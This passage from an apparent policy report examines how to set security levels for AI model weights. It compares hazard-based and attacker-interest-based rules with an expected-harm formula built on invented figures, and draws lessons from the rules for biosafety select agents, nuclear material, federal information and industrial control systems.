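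Universities are poorly placed to provide this control. According to Carter and Butchello, academic developers often lack the money, staff and infrastructure to manage access, and most scientific journals and many funders require authors to share their data and tools openly. In interviews, staff at US national laboratories were confident that they had the computers and procedures to host even very large biological models. A university could therefore keep a dangerous model at such a laboratory and let approved researchers query it without downloading the weights, though some foreign scientists might not trust a US government host.

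Carter and Butchello would restrict the most dangerous full models to identified users with a specific project that needs them, and would forbid those users from sharing them. This keeps out casual misusers, but unlike hosting the model in one place, it creates another copy to steal with every approved download, perhaps at a laboratory with weaker security than the first.

Low interest in these models may also be temporary. A thief currently needs some knowledge of biology and considerable computing skill to use most of them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that general AI agents can already do some of the work of choosing and operating such tools. As agents improve, more people will be able to use a stolen biological model, and more may think it worth stealing. But the Frontier Model Forum also expects that agents may increasingly be able to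 reproduce parts of a restricted tool from published papers and open software, so a would-be misuser might not need to steal it.

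## Combining hazard and attacker interest in one rule

Hazard and attacker interest lead to different levels for models such as the price forecaster and the protein designer. A developer or regulator could use either criterion by itself or combine the two, which gives six candidate rules:

- Hazard only: the level rises with the harm a stolen copy could do, whoever wants it.
- Interest only: the level rises with the strength of the attackers who want the weights, whatever they would do with them.
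- The higher of the two: the developer works out a level by each criterion and adopts the higher one.
- The lower of the two: the developer adopts the lower one instead.
- Hazard as the trigger: a model below some threshold of harm needs only basic security, and above the threshold the level depends on who wants the weights.
- Expected harm: the developer estimates the yearly harm from theft at each level, and picks the lowest level at which that harm is tolerable.

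The expected-harm rule needs the most information, but it is the best place to start because the other rules are special cases or approximations of it.

### Expected harm

For a model kept at security level *s*, the expected public harm from theft in a year is

*R*(*s*) = Σ *a* × *p*(*s*) × *H*

summed over every attacker. Here *a* is the number of attempts the attacker makes in a year, *p*(*s*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds against level *s*, and *H* is the public harm that follows from one successful theft by that attacker. The required security level is the lowest *s* at which *R*(*s*) is within a chosen tolerance. Attacker interest mainly affects *a*, attacker capacity mainly affects *p*(*s*), and model hazard is *H*. Strictly, *H* should include only marginal hazard.

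All the figures in the following example are invented. The only attackers are some criminal groups and one state, and their chances of success per attempt are:

| Attacker | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| A state | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Attackers want model A badly, but its theft would do little harm. Model B is dangerous, but few capable attackers want it. Model C is both dangerous and wanted. Harm is measured in arbitrary units, and the tolerance is 1 unit a year. Criminals stealing B or C would do ten times as much harm as the state stealing it, assuming that criminals would sell or publish the weights and the state would keep them.

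| Model | Attempts a year (criminals, state) | Harm per theft (criminals, state) | *R* at SL2 | *R* at SL3 | *R* at SL4 | *R* at SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2 | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.63 | 0.44 | 0.12 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1, 0.05 | 100, 10 | 3.45 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| C | 1, 2 | 100, 10 | 48 | 19 | 5 | 0.5 |

For B at SL2, for instance, the criminals contribute 0.1 × 0.3 × 100 = 3 units and the state contributes 0.05 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.45, for a total of 3.45, which exceeds the tolerance. At SL3 they contribute 0.5 and 0.35, and the total of 0.85 is within the tolerance, so B needs SL3. The same calculation shows that A needs SL2 and C needs SL5.

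At SL4 the state accounts for 4 of C's 5 units, although a theft by criminals would be far more harmful. SL4 stops 99% of the criminals' attempts but only 80% of the state's, and the state tries twice as often.

A rule based on hazard alone or attacker interest alone can't give all three models the right level. B and C are equally hazardous but need levels two steps apart. Attackers want A and C equally, but those two need levels three steps apart.

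The answers also depend on what counts as harm. Suppose a fifth of the models stolen by states leak to others and each then do another 100 units of harm. A state theft of B now does 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 30 units on average. B's expected harm is 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.7 × 30 = 1.55 at SL3, which is too much, and 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.2 × 30 = 0.4 at SL4, so B needs SL4. The same assumption raises C's expected harm at SL5 to 0.1 + 2 × 0.02 × 30 = 1.3, so even the highest level isn't enough. C's developer would have to make the model less dangerous, not build it, or persuade somebody to accept a higher tolerance.

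Or suppose that a government counts the loss of a national lead as 5 units of harm. Theft of A by a state then does 5.3 units of harm instead of 0.3. The expected harm is 0.003 + 2 × 0.2 × 5.3 ≈ 2.12 at SL4 and about 0.21 at SL5, so A needs SL5 instead of SL2. This three-level increase comes entirely from a judgement about whose losses matter, since the model and its attackers are unchanged.

### How the simpler rules relate to the formula

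The formula becomes a hazard-only rule if the developer assumes the same number of attempts for every model. A cautious developer might assume that attackers want every model as much as they want C. B's expected harm then equals C's, so B gets SL5, while A stays at SL2. If the developer instead assumes the same harm for every model, the formula becomes an interest-only rule. If every theft is as harmful as a theft of C, A gets SL5 and B stays at SL3.

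| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard only, every model as wanted as C | SL2 | SL5 | SL5 |
| Interest only, every model as harmful as C | SL5 | SL3 | SL5 |
| The higher of the two | SL5 | SL5 | SL5 |
| The lower of the two | SL2 | SL3 | SL5 |
| Hazard as the trigger, at 10 units per theft | SL2 | SL3 | SL5 |
| Expected harm | SL2 | SL3 | SL5 |

Taking the lower of the two levels gives the right answer every time here. *R*(*s*) rises with both *a* and *H*, so overstating either of them can only raise the level. If no model is more wanted by attackers or more harmful than C, both single-criterion levels are at least as high as they need to be, so the lower one is enough.

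That guarantee holds only if the assumptions are pessimistic. If a hazard-only rule assumed that attackers want every model as little as they want B, it would put C at SL3, and the lower-of-two rule would leave it there. A university would make a similar mistake if it gave its protein designer SL2 only because few people want it. In the example, B's expected harm at SL2 is more than three times the tolerance.

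Taking the higher of the two levels is always safe under the same pessimistic assumptions, but it puts all three models at SL5. A developer with one secure facility and a few models might accept that. The rule doesn't help a developer with many models decide which to protect first.

The trigger rule also gives the right levels, and it needs less information than the formula because the developer only has to decide whether a model's harm is above the trigger. But it can give too little protection to models just below the trigger. For example, a model that attackers want as much as C, but whose theft would do 9 units of harm, would get SL2, where the expected harm from the state alone would be 2 × 0.9 × 9 = 16.2 units a year. A lower trigger, or several triggers in steps, would reduce the problem.

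The choice of rule matters less for frontier general models, because hazard and attacker interest mostly rise together. If they always did, either criterion would rank models in the same order, and a developer could use whichever was easier to measure.

ISA/IEC 62443-3-2, a standard for industrial control systems, applies the criteria one after the other. According to ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance's *Leveraging ISA 62443-3-2 For IACS Risk Assessment and Risk Related Strategies* (2021), a company often begins by setting the likelihood of a successful attack to one, so that only the consequences count. If the risk is tolerable even then, the company can skip the detailed assessment. Otherwise it estimates the likelihood, considering attackers' skills, resources and motivation, and sets a target security level for each part of the system.

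Model A would pass that first screening. Even if all three yearly attempts succeeded, they would cause only 0.9 units of harm, so nobody needs to estimate how skilled the thieves are. The Alliance expects few industrial systems to pass, since their failures can kill people.

### Objections to multiplying

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted methods based on a very similar product, Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence. The three factors correspond to *a*, *p*(*s*) and *H*. *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) argues that the product is a poor guide to protecting infrastructure from terrorists, because it ignores correlations between the factors, the resulting risks don't sum correctly, and a defender can't use the scores to work out how best to divide its resources. Cox also considered the numbers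 for the three factors subjective and ambiguous.

The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted threat, vulnerability and consequence as a sensible way to break risk into parts. It found that multiplying the three works well for floods and earthquakes, but judged the product "not an adequate calculation tool" for terrorism.

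Correlation between hazard and attacker interest can change the security level a model needs. Suppose a developer thinks there is an even chance that its new model can speed up AI research. If it can, a state will try to steal it twice a year and a theft will do 10 units of harm. If it can't, the state won't try and a theft would be harmless. The averages are one attempt a year and 5 units of harm per theft. If each attempt has a 0.2 chance of success at SL4, the product is 1 × 0.2 × 5 = 1, just within the tolerance. But the true expected harm is 0.5 × (2 × 0.2 × 10) = 2, so the model needs SL5. Calculating the expected harm in each case before averaging avoids this error, and the National Research Council agrees that analysts can handle correlations this way in principle.

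Adding up the harm also counts repeated thefts in full, although a second copy of the same weights is worth little to the state. At SL2 the state would steal C 1.8 times a year on average, and counting only the first theft would cut its contribution from 18 units to about 10. This hardly affects the required level, because repeated thefts are common only at levels that are far too low. Adding up harm across developers matters more. If ten developers each kept one model exactly at the tolerance, the public would face 10 units of expected harm a year, or less if some of the models had the same dangerous abilities.

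### Attackers who adapt

The National Research Council's deeper objection is that a choice affecting one factor changes the others. Unlike a flood, a spy can study a company's defences and choose another target.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, give an example in which terrorists have the resources for only one of two attacks. The first has a 30% chance of success and the second 60%, and either would kill a million people. The defender can prepare heavily for one attack, cutting its deaths to 100,000, or lightly for both, cutting the deaths from either to 200,000. If the terrorists base their choice on those odds, they will choose the second attack, so the defender should prepare heavily for it.

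But the terrorists may be able to find out beforehand whether the second attack would work. There is a 40% chance that it wouldn't, in which case they switch to the first. A defender who goes by the original odds prepares only for the second attack, which saves an expected 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives. Preparing lightly for both would save more, 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

A state with a recruit inside an AI company might learn that one copy of the weights is badly protected, or wait until a server is misconfigured. An attacker who tries only when the odds are good will succeed more often than an estimate of the average chance suggests.

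Attackers can also move from one model to another. Suppose the state responds to stronger security at C by redirecting a tenth of its attempts, 0.2 a year, to B, because B can do part of the same work. The state now makes 0.25 attempts a year on B. This raises B's expected harm at SL3 to 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.25, so B now needs SL4.

Adaptation can also help the defender. If a state would gain 100 from the weights and spend 10 on an attempt, the attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 10%. The state would attack at SL4, where the chance is 20%, but not at SL5, where the chance is 2%. SL5 would therefore remove the state's whole contribution to *R*, whereas the simple formula still includes two attempts a year.

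Cox prefers methods in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses a defence based on those predictions. McGill, Ayyub and Kaminskiy (2007), in *Risk Analysis for Critical Asset Protection*, had already proposed a version of the product in which the likelihood of attack changes with the defences. For model weights, this means replacing *a* with *a*(*s*), an estimate of how often an attacker would still try at each security level. This formula is better, but it requires the developer to know what the weights are worth to a foreign intelligence service.

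Pooled statistics can also mislead. In another of Brown and Cox's invented examples, one type of attack works about half as well as a second type for both elite and ordinary attackers. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their attempts with the first type and 91% with the second, and ordinary attackers in 5% and 10%. The first type still looks like the greater weakness overall, with a success rate of 46% against 11%, because elite attackers mostly used it. A developer using the expected-harm formula can avoid this particular error by estimating *p*(*s*) separately for each class of attacker. A company that used its overall rate of repelled intrusions would make it.

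Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended the product in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator" of terrorism risk. Brown and Cox wrote in response to that paper. When Ezell objected that simple examples don't show which method works on real problems, Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that a simple counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, but a developer choosing among a few levels for one model has an easier task than a government dividing a budget among thousands of targets. A rough indicator may be enough for the developer when expected harm is far from the tolerance. C's expected harm at SL3 is nineteen times the tolerance, so fairly large errors in the inputs wouldn't make SL3 acceptable.

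### Numbers nobody has

Nobody has published a value of *p*(*s*) for stealing model weights. RAND's feasibility scores are a poor substitute because the experts who gave them imagined an average technology company at about SL1 and counted an attack as a success even if it only brought the attacker closer to the weights. The scores also include the attacker's willingness to carry out the attack, so multiplying them by *a* would count some of the attacker's interest twice.

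Values of *a* are no easier to find for states, since most of their attempts stay secret. Brown and Cox cite research by Philip Tetlock to argue that experts predict the actions of foreign governments and fighters slightly worse than chance, though this claim concerns political and military events rather than intrusions. A company can count many of the criminal attempts on its own network, but it has little evidence for estimating whether an intelligence service will try once in twenty years or twice a year.

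The tolerance is a choice rather than a measurement, and the companies' policies have mostly failed to define one. In the example, halving the tolerance to 0.5 moves A to SL3 and B to SL4.

According to the National Research Council, even mature assessments of natural and industrial hazards commonly have uncertainties of a factor of 3 to 10 or more. B needs SL4 if its true expected harm is three times the estimate, SL5 if it is ten times the estimate, and only SL2 if it is a tenth of the estimate. Errors of a size common in hazard assessment could therefore put B at any level in the example.

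Brown and Cox suggest dealing with such ignorance by *robust optimisation*, in which the defender considers all the probabilities that fit what it knows and chooses the action with the best worst case. For model weights, this leads back to the simpler rules. A developer that can estimate the harm but knows only that the number of attempts is between zero and C's number would plan for C's number, and so follow the hazard-only rule. If it knew the attackers but not the harm, it would follow the interest-only rule.

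The Federal Emergency Management Agency made a modest change in the same direction. The National Research Council reports that the agency cut the weight of threat from 0.20 to 0.10 in some grant programmes so that its priorities would depend less on assumptions about how terrorists might attack.

### The costs of too much and too little security

Planning for the worst case can also lead to overspending. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* examines more than a trillion dollars of added American security spending in the decade after 2001 and concludes that it was excessive. By its estimate, the measures would have had to stop 1,667 otherwise successful attacks a year, more than four a day, to justify their cost. It blames officials for concentrating on worst cases and neglecting how unlikely they were, a mistake that a rule based only on hazard would also encourage.

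Security may hurt an AI company mainly by slowing its research. Brundage argues that if fewer employees can use the weights or discuss how a model works, fewer people can help solve each research problem. A company couldn't sustain a policy that halved the speed of its research while competitors kept their pace, or that annoyed its researchers so much that they joined a competitor. Some traditional security measures could even destroy the advantage they are meant to protect. For example, American developers rely on many foreign researchers, and requiring everyone to have a security clearance would shut many of them out.

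Research on making models safe would slow down too. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a personal post by a member of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, says the effect may be stronger there than in other AI research. Work on monitoring and controlling powerful models needs many people to experiment on the newest ones, and strict security would make them wait for approvals and limit the data they could take out. The post also warns that in-house software, which a company might write to avoid depending on outsiders, tends to have more undiscovered flaws than widely used public tools. A company that adopts a higher security level could therefore get less protection than it expected. Even so, the post considers these drawbacks a minimal burden for anyone developing technology that might cause extreme harm.

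Too little security also does harm, since choosing SL3 for C instead of SL5 exposes the public to 18.5 more units of expected harm every year. But a level that is too low can still be much better than the one below it. Moving C from SL2 to SL3 cuts the criminals' contribution to expected harm from 30 units to 5, though the state's falls only from 18 to 14. The Apollo researcher makes the same point without numbers. In their view, a state that steals a model would probably try to keep it from terrorists, so reducing the number of parties able to steal it helps even if the most capable one still can.

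Google DeepMind weighs these costs explicitly in its framework. It says that state actors might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks, but recommends only level 2+ because automated defences and social adaptation could limit the damage and higher levels would bring "costs to innovation". For a model that could fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, it recommends level 4 despite those costs, and adds that the whole field must adopt this level. The framework considers the right factors, but without figures for either the harm or the slowdown in innovation, outsiders can't tell how close the decision on cyberattacks was.

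A developer could account for cost by choosing the level with the lowest sum of expected harm and yearly cost, instead of using a tolerance. Suppose that moving from SL2 to SL3 costs 0.5 units a year, to SL4 costs 2, and to SL5 costs 8. A stays at SL2 and B at SL3, but C drops to SL4, where its total is 5 + 2 = 7, compared with 0.5 + 8 = 8.5 at SL5. If the same facility could hold a second model like C at no extra cost, SL5 would again have the lower total, because spending 6 more units would prevent 9 units of expected harm.

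Adding delay and harm together like this gives a unit of delay for a company the same weight as a unit of harm to strangers. That suits a government deciding what is best overall, if it trusts the figures. Letting the company apply the rule is dangerous because the company bears the delay but little of the harm.

### When a simple rule does better

A developer can often get the answer it wants from the expected-harm formula. It could keep B at SL3 by estimating that criminals will try to steal the model once every ten years rather than once every seven, and nobody could prove the estimate wrong. A regulator would therefore do better with a rule based on published hazard tests, even if the rule over-protects some models. The case for such a rule is stronger when most of the models it covers are frontier general models.

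Estimates of interest are worth making when the differences are very large. In the example, the state tries to steal C forty times as often as B, and a university shouldn't have to build defences against C's attackers just because its protein designer is equally dangerous. The trigger rule can reflect such a difference without counting attempts, because it only requires a judgement about which classes of attacker have a serious reason to try. A regulator could also set a minimum of SL3 or SL4 for every model above the trigger to allow for onward leakage.

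The formula still helps identify which disagreements matter. The level for B depends on how often criminals would try to steal the weights and whether states would let them leak, so those are the questions worth investigating. C would need at least SL4 even if its expected harm were only a tenth of the estimate, so its developer can start building for SL4 before the numbers are settled.

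## How biosafety, nuclear and information security rules choose between the two

Governments graded the protection of microbes, nuclear material and government information long before anyone needed to guard model weights. Their rules mostly use one test to grade an object by the harm it could do and another to determine which attackers its defences should stop. They rarely involve calculating expected harm.

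### Biosafety separates accidents from theft

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) sorts microbes into four risk groups by how ill they make people and whether the disease can be treated or prevented, not by who might want to steal them. Florida State University's *Risk Groups and Associated Agents from the NIH Guidelines* reproduces the list. Microbes in group 1 don't make healthy adults ill, and those in group 2 cause disease that is rarely serious and often treatable or preventable. Group 3 covers serious or lethal diseases for which treatment may exist, and group 4 those for which it usually doesn't.

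A separate scale, from biosafety level 1 (BSL-1) to BSL-4, specifies the equipment and working practices that stop a microbe from infecting staff or escaping. The microbe's risk group is only one factor in choosing the level. Under NIH (2024), the first step in choosing containment is to assess the microbe. The core principle of the standard American manual, CDC's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, is "protocol-driven risk assessment", so the planned experiment matters too. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Biosafety/Biocontainment Plan Guidance*, written for laboratories that hold dangerous microbes, recommends BSL-2 for anthrax diagnostic tests that neither grow the bacterium nor risk spraying it into the air. All other work with anthrax needs BSL-3.

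Containment prevents microbes from escaping but protects less well against theft. In the US, the Federal Select Agent Program's rules provide that protection. According to the program's *About Us*, these rules go back to a 1995 case in which a microbiologist bought three vials of plague bacteria under false pretences. Congress strengthened them after the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people, and the program now regulates 63 agents and toxins.

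In 2012 the government began ranking these agents by their relative potential for misuse (Federal Register, 2012). It put the worst into Tier 1, those that someone could deliberately use to kill many people or do devastating damage to the economy or public confidence. Any laboratory with a listed agent needs a security plan that matches the agent's risk and intended use. For Tier 1 agents, the Department of Agriculture's version of the rule (eCFR, *§ 121.11 Security*) also requires checks on employees' suitability and at least three security barriers. Guards or police must also arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers can hold an intruder until they do.

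A microbe's risk group is a poor guide to its security status:

| Agent | NIH risk group | Security status since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 2 | Tier 1 |
| *Clostridium botulinum*, which makes botulinum toxin | 2 | Tier 1 |
| *Brucella abortus* and *Brucella suis* | 3 | Not listed |
| Lassa virus | 4 | Listed, but not Tier 1 |
| Ebola virus | 4 | Tier 1 |

A laboratory worker who catches anthrax will probably recover if given antibiotics promptly and is very unlikely to infect anyone else, which fits its low American risk group. European rules put anthrax in group 3, so the American rating may be somewhat low. But anthrax spores survive for decades and an attacker can spread them through the air, which fits its place in the highest security tier. Lassa virus is the opposite case, in the highest risk group but outside the highest security tier.

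Tier 1 status reflects an agent's hazard and, it seems, past interest in using it as a weapon. *Trimming tiers* (Wells, Grisham and Parker, 2025) compared the 15 Tier 1 agents with the other 48 on the list. It found evidence of weapons research or development for 80% of the Tier 1 agents and 52% of the others. Average untreated mortality was 48% in Tier 1 and 24% outside it, but the groups hardly differed in whether the agents spread from host to host. The comparison is rough because Tier 1 is small and weapons programmes are secretive. Those programmes also presumably chose microbes that would make good weapons, so their choices are partly evidence of hazard.

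Harm to livestock can also justify a high security level. The Department of Agriculture's rule is even stricter for the viruses that cause foot-and-mouth disease and rinderpest. Laboratories that hold them need four barriers and an armed patrol that can respond within five minutes.

### Hard cases in the 2025 changes

The government last revised the list in January 2025, when it removed three species of *Brucella*, bacteria that mainly infect animals. They kill few people, rarely spread between people and respond to treatment, according to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024), which gave these as reasons for the removal. APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's inspection service, noted that the recommended biosafety levels would not change. A laboratory should still use BSL-3 to protect its staff from *Brucella*, but it no longer has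 to meet the program's rules against theft.

The same revision moved Nipah virus into Tier 1. Nine of the ten commenters opposed the move, and eight of them thought the justification didn't set Nipah apart from other group 4 agents on the list. CDC, the US public health agency, replied that Nipah spreads between people, infects them at a low dose and kills an estimated 40% to 100% of those infected. CDC seems to have based its decision on hazard, because these are all facts about the virus and it cited no evidence that anyone was trying to obtain it. The upgrade also added little burden, because every laboratory registered for Nipah already held other Tier 1 agents.

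CDC concluded that the bacteria that make botulinum toxin don't meet the Tier 1 standard. But it kept them in Tier 1 with the toxin because laboratories would struggle to apply different rules to a toxin and the organism that produces it. An AI developer could have a similar problem with a dangerous model and the partly trained versions that somebody could finish training.

The safety rules are changing too. On 19 August 2026, NIH published a draft policy that will eventually replace the guidelines containing the risk groups, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. The current guidelines cover work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, while the draft covers all biohazards and relaxes the requirements for low-risk research, according to NIH's *Request for Comment*. The comment period ended on 19 October.

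### Nuclear categories and the design basis threat

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) recommends grading nuclear material by its type, its quantity and how radioactive it has become in a reactor. Category I, which needs the strongest protection, starts at 2 kilograms of unirradiated plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. For its inspections, the agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as roughly enough for a bomb. Category I therefore starts well below that amount, and someone who stole all the material from a site just at the threshold would probably need to steal from several more sites to make a bomb.

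The US Department of Energy also uses "attractiveness" levels, from A for assembled weapons to E for material such as highly irradiated fuel. Despite the name, the levels reflect how readily someone could turn the material into a weapon, so they are closer to a measure of hazard than of attacker interest. Three kilograms of plutonium are in Category I as pure metal but in Category II as an oxide, which a thief would have to process first. Charles Bathke and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of attractiveness based on physical properties such as the mass a bomb would need and the heat and radiation the material gives off.

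Categories and attractiveness levels don't specify which attackers the guards should expect. For that, regulators write a *design basis threat*, a description of the attackers that a facility must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes an outline and keeps details such as the number of attackers secret. The outline describes well-trained people who are willing to kill or die, carry automatic weapons and may have help from an insider. A licensed site has to be able to prevent theft by such a group if

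grams of uranium-235 + 2.5 × (grams of uranium-233 + grams of plutonium) ≥ 5,000

counting uranium-235 only where the uranium is enriched to 20% or more. A site with 3 kilograms of uranium-235 and 1 kilogram of plutonium scores 5,500. It is over the threshold, although neither material would reach it alone.

Above the threshold, a site must be ready for these attackers whether or not anyone seems interested. The material's hazard determines whether the site needs a strong defence, and a general judgement about attackers determines how strong. Material that is valuable but not dangerous gets much less protection. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor can be worth millions of dollars, but it is only Category III because nobody can make a bomb from it without enriching it further.

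Spent fuel needs separate assessments for theft and sabotage. Its radiation makes it hard to steal, but someone who blew it up could contaminate the surroundings. The NRC therefore has one design basis threat for theft and another for sabotage, and the IAEA recommends basing protection against sabotage on how much radiation could escape.

### Impact ratings for government information

US federal agencies first rate their information only by the harm a security failure could cause. Under FIPS 199, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2004, an agency rates the harm as low, moderate or high for each of three failures: someone reads the information without permission, someone alters it, or it becomes unavailable. A companion standard, FIPS 200, gives the whole system the highest of the three ratings. The agency considers likely attackers only afterwards, when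 it assesses risk and adjusts the standard set of security measures for that rating.

Impact under FIPS 199 is broader than model hazard because it includes the owner's losses. If a trading firm used the standard, the theft of its price forecaster could be high-impact just because the firm would lose a lot of money. A model that helped novices make a pathogen would also be high-impact, and the scale has no higher rating to separate the two.

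NIST covers the most capable attackers in a separate document, SP 800-172 (2021), which adds to the ordinary requirements for sensitive government information that contractors hold. The extra measures are designed on the assumption that a skilled and persistent attacker will sometimes get in, so they also limit the damage and help the system recover. Limiting what an intruder can reach would help protect model weights, but recovery measures can't reverse the theft once the weights have been copied.

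Contractors need the extra measures only when an agency requires them for information connected with a critical programme or high-value asset. NIST explains that such programmes and assets are potential targets for advanced attackers, so the importance of the information is a rough sign of who will want it. This sign works for a missile design but would be less reliable for the university's protein-design model.

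### The dispute over IEC 62443

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for industrial control systems, the computers that run factories, power stations and railways. Like RAND, it defines its security levels by the attacker, although the level numbers don't correspond to RAND's. Braband (2016), in *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4*, sets out the four definitions:

| IEC level | What it protects against | Attacker's resources | Attacker's skills | Attacker's motivation |
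|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Casual or accidental violations | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| 2 | Deliberate attacks by simple means | Few | General | Low |
| 3 | Deliberate attacks by sophisticated means | Moderate | Specific to control systems | Moderate |
| 4 | Deliberate attacks by sophisticated means | Extended | Specific to control systems | High |

Critics object that these definitions leave out the consequences of an attack. Suppose an unskilled intruder could kill hundreds of people by opening the wrong valve at a chemical plant, but skilled attackers have no interest in the plant. Designers who considered only the likely attackers would choose level 2, the same as for a bottling plant that attracts similar intruders.

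In Industrial Cyber's *The Mental Miser of the OT Security World*, a reviewer of the original standard complains that the levels have no direct link to risk reduction, which is a growing problem for engineers who base their designs on risk analysis. PERA's *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)* adds that levels based on attackers make it hard to compare a cyber risk with the other risks a company could spend money on, and reports that many companies define their levels by consequences instead. On one such scale, the worst outcome at level 1 is a mild inconvenience, such as a nuisance alarm.

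Defenders answer that the definitions describe what each level can stop, and that choosing a target level is a separate step. That step uses the risk assessment in IEC's *Security for industrial automation and control systems* (ISA/IEC 62443-3-2, 2020), which starts by assuming an attack will happen. The ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance includes injuries and environmental damage in the risk, so the chemical plant would get a high initial target even if nobody seemed to want to attack it.

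This answers the charge that the standard ignores consequences, but it doesn't explain how to turn a risk into a type of attacker. A 2015 draft of the risk assessment standard offered an example formula. The designer scores likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, multiplies the scores to get *R*, and sets the target level at

min{4, ⌊*R*/4 − 1/4⌋}

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. An unlikely event (2) with a critical impact (5) gives *R* = 10 and level 2, and so does a certain event (5) with a minor impact (2). If the designer treats every attack as certain, impacts of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to levels 1, 2, 3 and 4, and an impact of 5 also leads to level 4. The formula then becomes a hazard-only rule.

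Braband, who works for Siemens, argued that the formula contradicts the rest of the series. The formula measures how much a designer needs to reduce the risk, whereas the levels elsewhere describe attackers, and the draft didn't explain why the two should match. He also pointed out that the scores are only rankings. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores has no clear meaning. The draft also didn't justify treating a risk of 4 as tolerable.

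Level 2 should stop an unskilled intruder at the chemical plant, however many people that intruder could kill. Level 3 saves lives only if the designers are wrong about who will attack, or if level 2 defences sometimes fail against unskilled attackers. Both can happen, and a plant where one failure could kill hundreds has more reason to pay for the extra protection. The defenders are therefore right to consider consequences when choosing a target level, but a high impact score alone doesn't show how much extra protection is needed.

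ISA (2016) describes a method in which engineers take each accident in a plant's existing safety analysis, check whether a hacker could cause it, and use the results to derive the required security level. Braband would start every safety-related system at level 1, test each threat against an agreed table of tolerable risks, and raise the level only where the risk was still too high. IEC 62443 grades seven kinds of protection separately, including user authentication, data confidentiality and availability, so designers can choose a different level for each. An AI developer could likewise set a high level for keeping weights secret without requiring equally strong guarantees that the model never goes offline.

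According to Industrial Cyber, the experts who tried to revise the IEC definitions drew up four alternatives, two of them based on risk. Most of the experts seemed to prefer a definition based on risk reduction, but a representative of the IEC, the international body behind the standard, hesitated to support such a large change. Such a definition would have a serious drawback for model weights, because a developer that knew only how much a level reduced its risk wouldn't know whether the level could stop a criminal group or an intelligence agency.

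### What carries over to model weights

The design basis threat may be the most useful of these ideas for protecting weights. AI developers know little about foreign agencies' plans and have a financial reason to underestimate the threat. A government could use its own intelligence to describe the attackers that every developer with a sufficiently hazardous model must withstand, so that no developer could save money by assuming that spies would choose a competitor. It could publish an outline of that description and share the details privately with developers, as the NRC does with the nuclear facilities it regulates.

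Nuclear rules are less helpful for attacks by states. As of 2025, the NRC did not require reactor operators to design their plants against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. Defending the country is the armed forces' job, and an armed raid on a power station would be an act of war. A foreign intelligence service can try to copy weights over a network without risking a war, so a design basis threat for the most hazardous models would have to include states.

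The Tier 1 principle of delaying an intruder until help arrives also works for large models. If network transfers were limited to 10 megabytes a second (an invented figure), an attacker would need nearly six days to copy 5 terabytes of weights, which would give the developer time to notice and cut the connection. Copying a 2-gigabyte biological model would take less than four minutes. Delay only helps if someone is watching, so the Tier 1 rules also require alarms and people who can interpret them.

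Nuclear material accounting is hard to apply to model weights. Nuclear operators weigh and measure their material, so a large theft should show up as a shortfall against their records, and police may recover what is missing. Someone who copies weights leaves the original in place, and finding one stolen copy doesn't show that there are no others.

Microbes are a closer comparison because a thief can take a few cells unnoticed and grow more. The FBI concluded that the anthrax in the 2001 letters came from a flask at a US Army laboratory and that the scientist in charge of the flask was the attacker. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. The Select Agent Program reports no confirmed thefts from registered laboratories since 2003, but that count could easily miss an insider taking a small sample. Stolen weights would probably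 spread faster and more widely than a stolen microbe, because anybody can copy a file, but growing anthrax and turning it into a weapon takes skill.

Limits on quantity don't carry over to model weights at all. The 2025 revision raised the exempt amount of conotoxins, a group of toxins, from 100 to 200 milligrams after the government modelled how much an attacker would need. A thief needs only one copy of the weights and can share it with others without losing it.

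Slow changes to grades are also less of a problem in the other fields. Plutonium is as suitable for a bomb as it was in 1945, but a model can lose most of its marginal hazard within months if an open-weight model catches up. In March 2020, CDC first asked for comments on changing the list, and 325 of the 335 responses supported removing at least one species of *Brucella*, but the removal took effect almost five years later. Wells and colleagues found no published criteria for moving an agent out of Tier 1, whose membership has changed only by two additions since 2012. They argue that the strict rules also discourage research that could make the agents less dangerous. Anyone who writes a similar rule for weights should decide in advance what would lower a model's level, such as the release of an open-weight model that does equally well on the same hazard tests.

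## How AI developers set the security level

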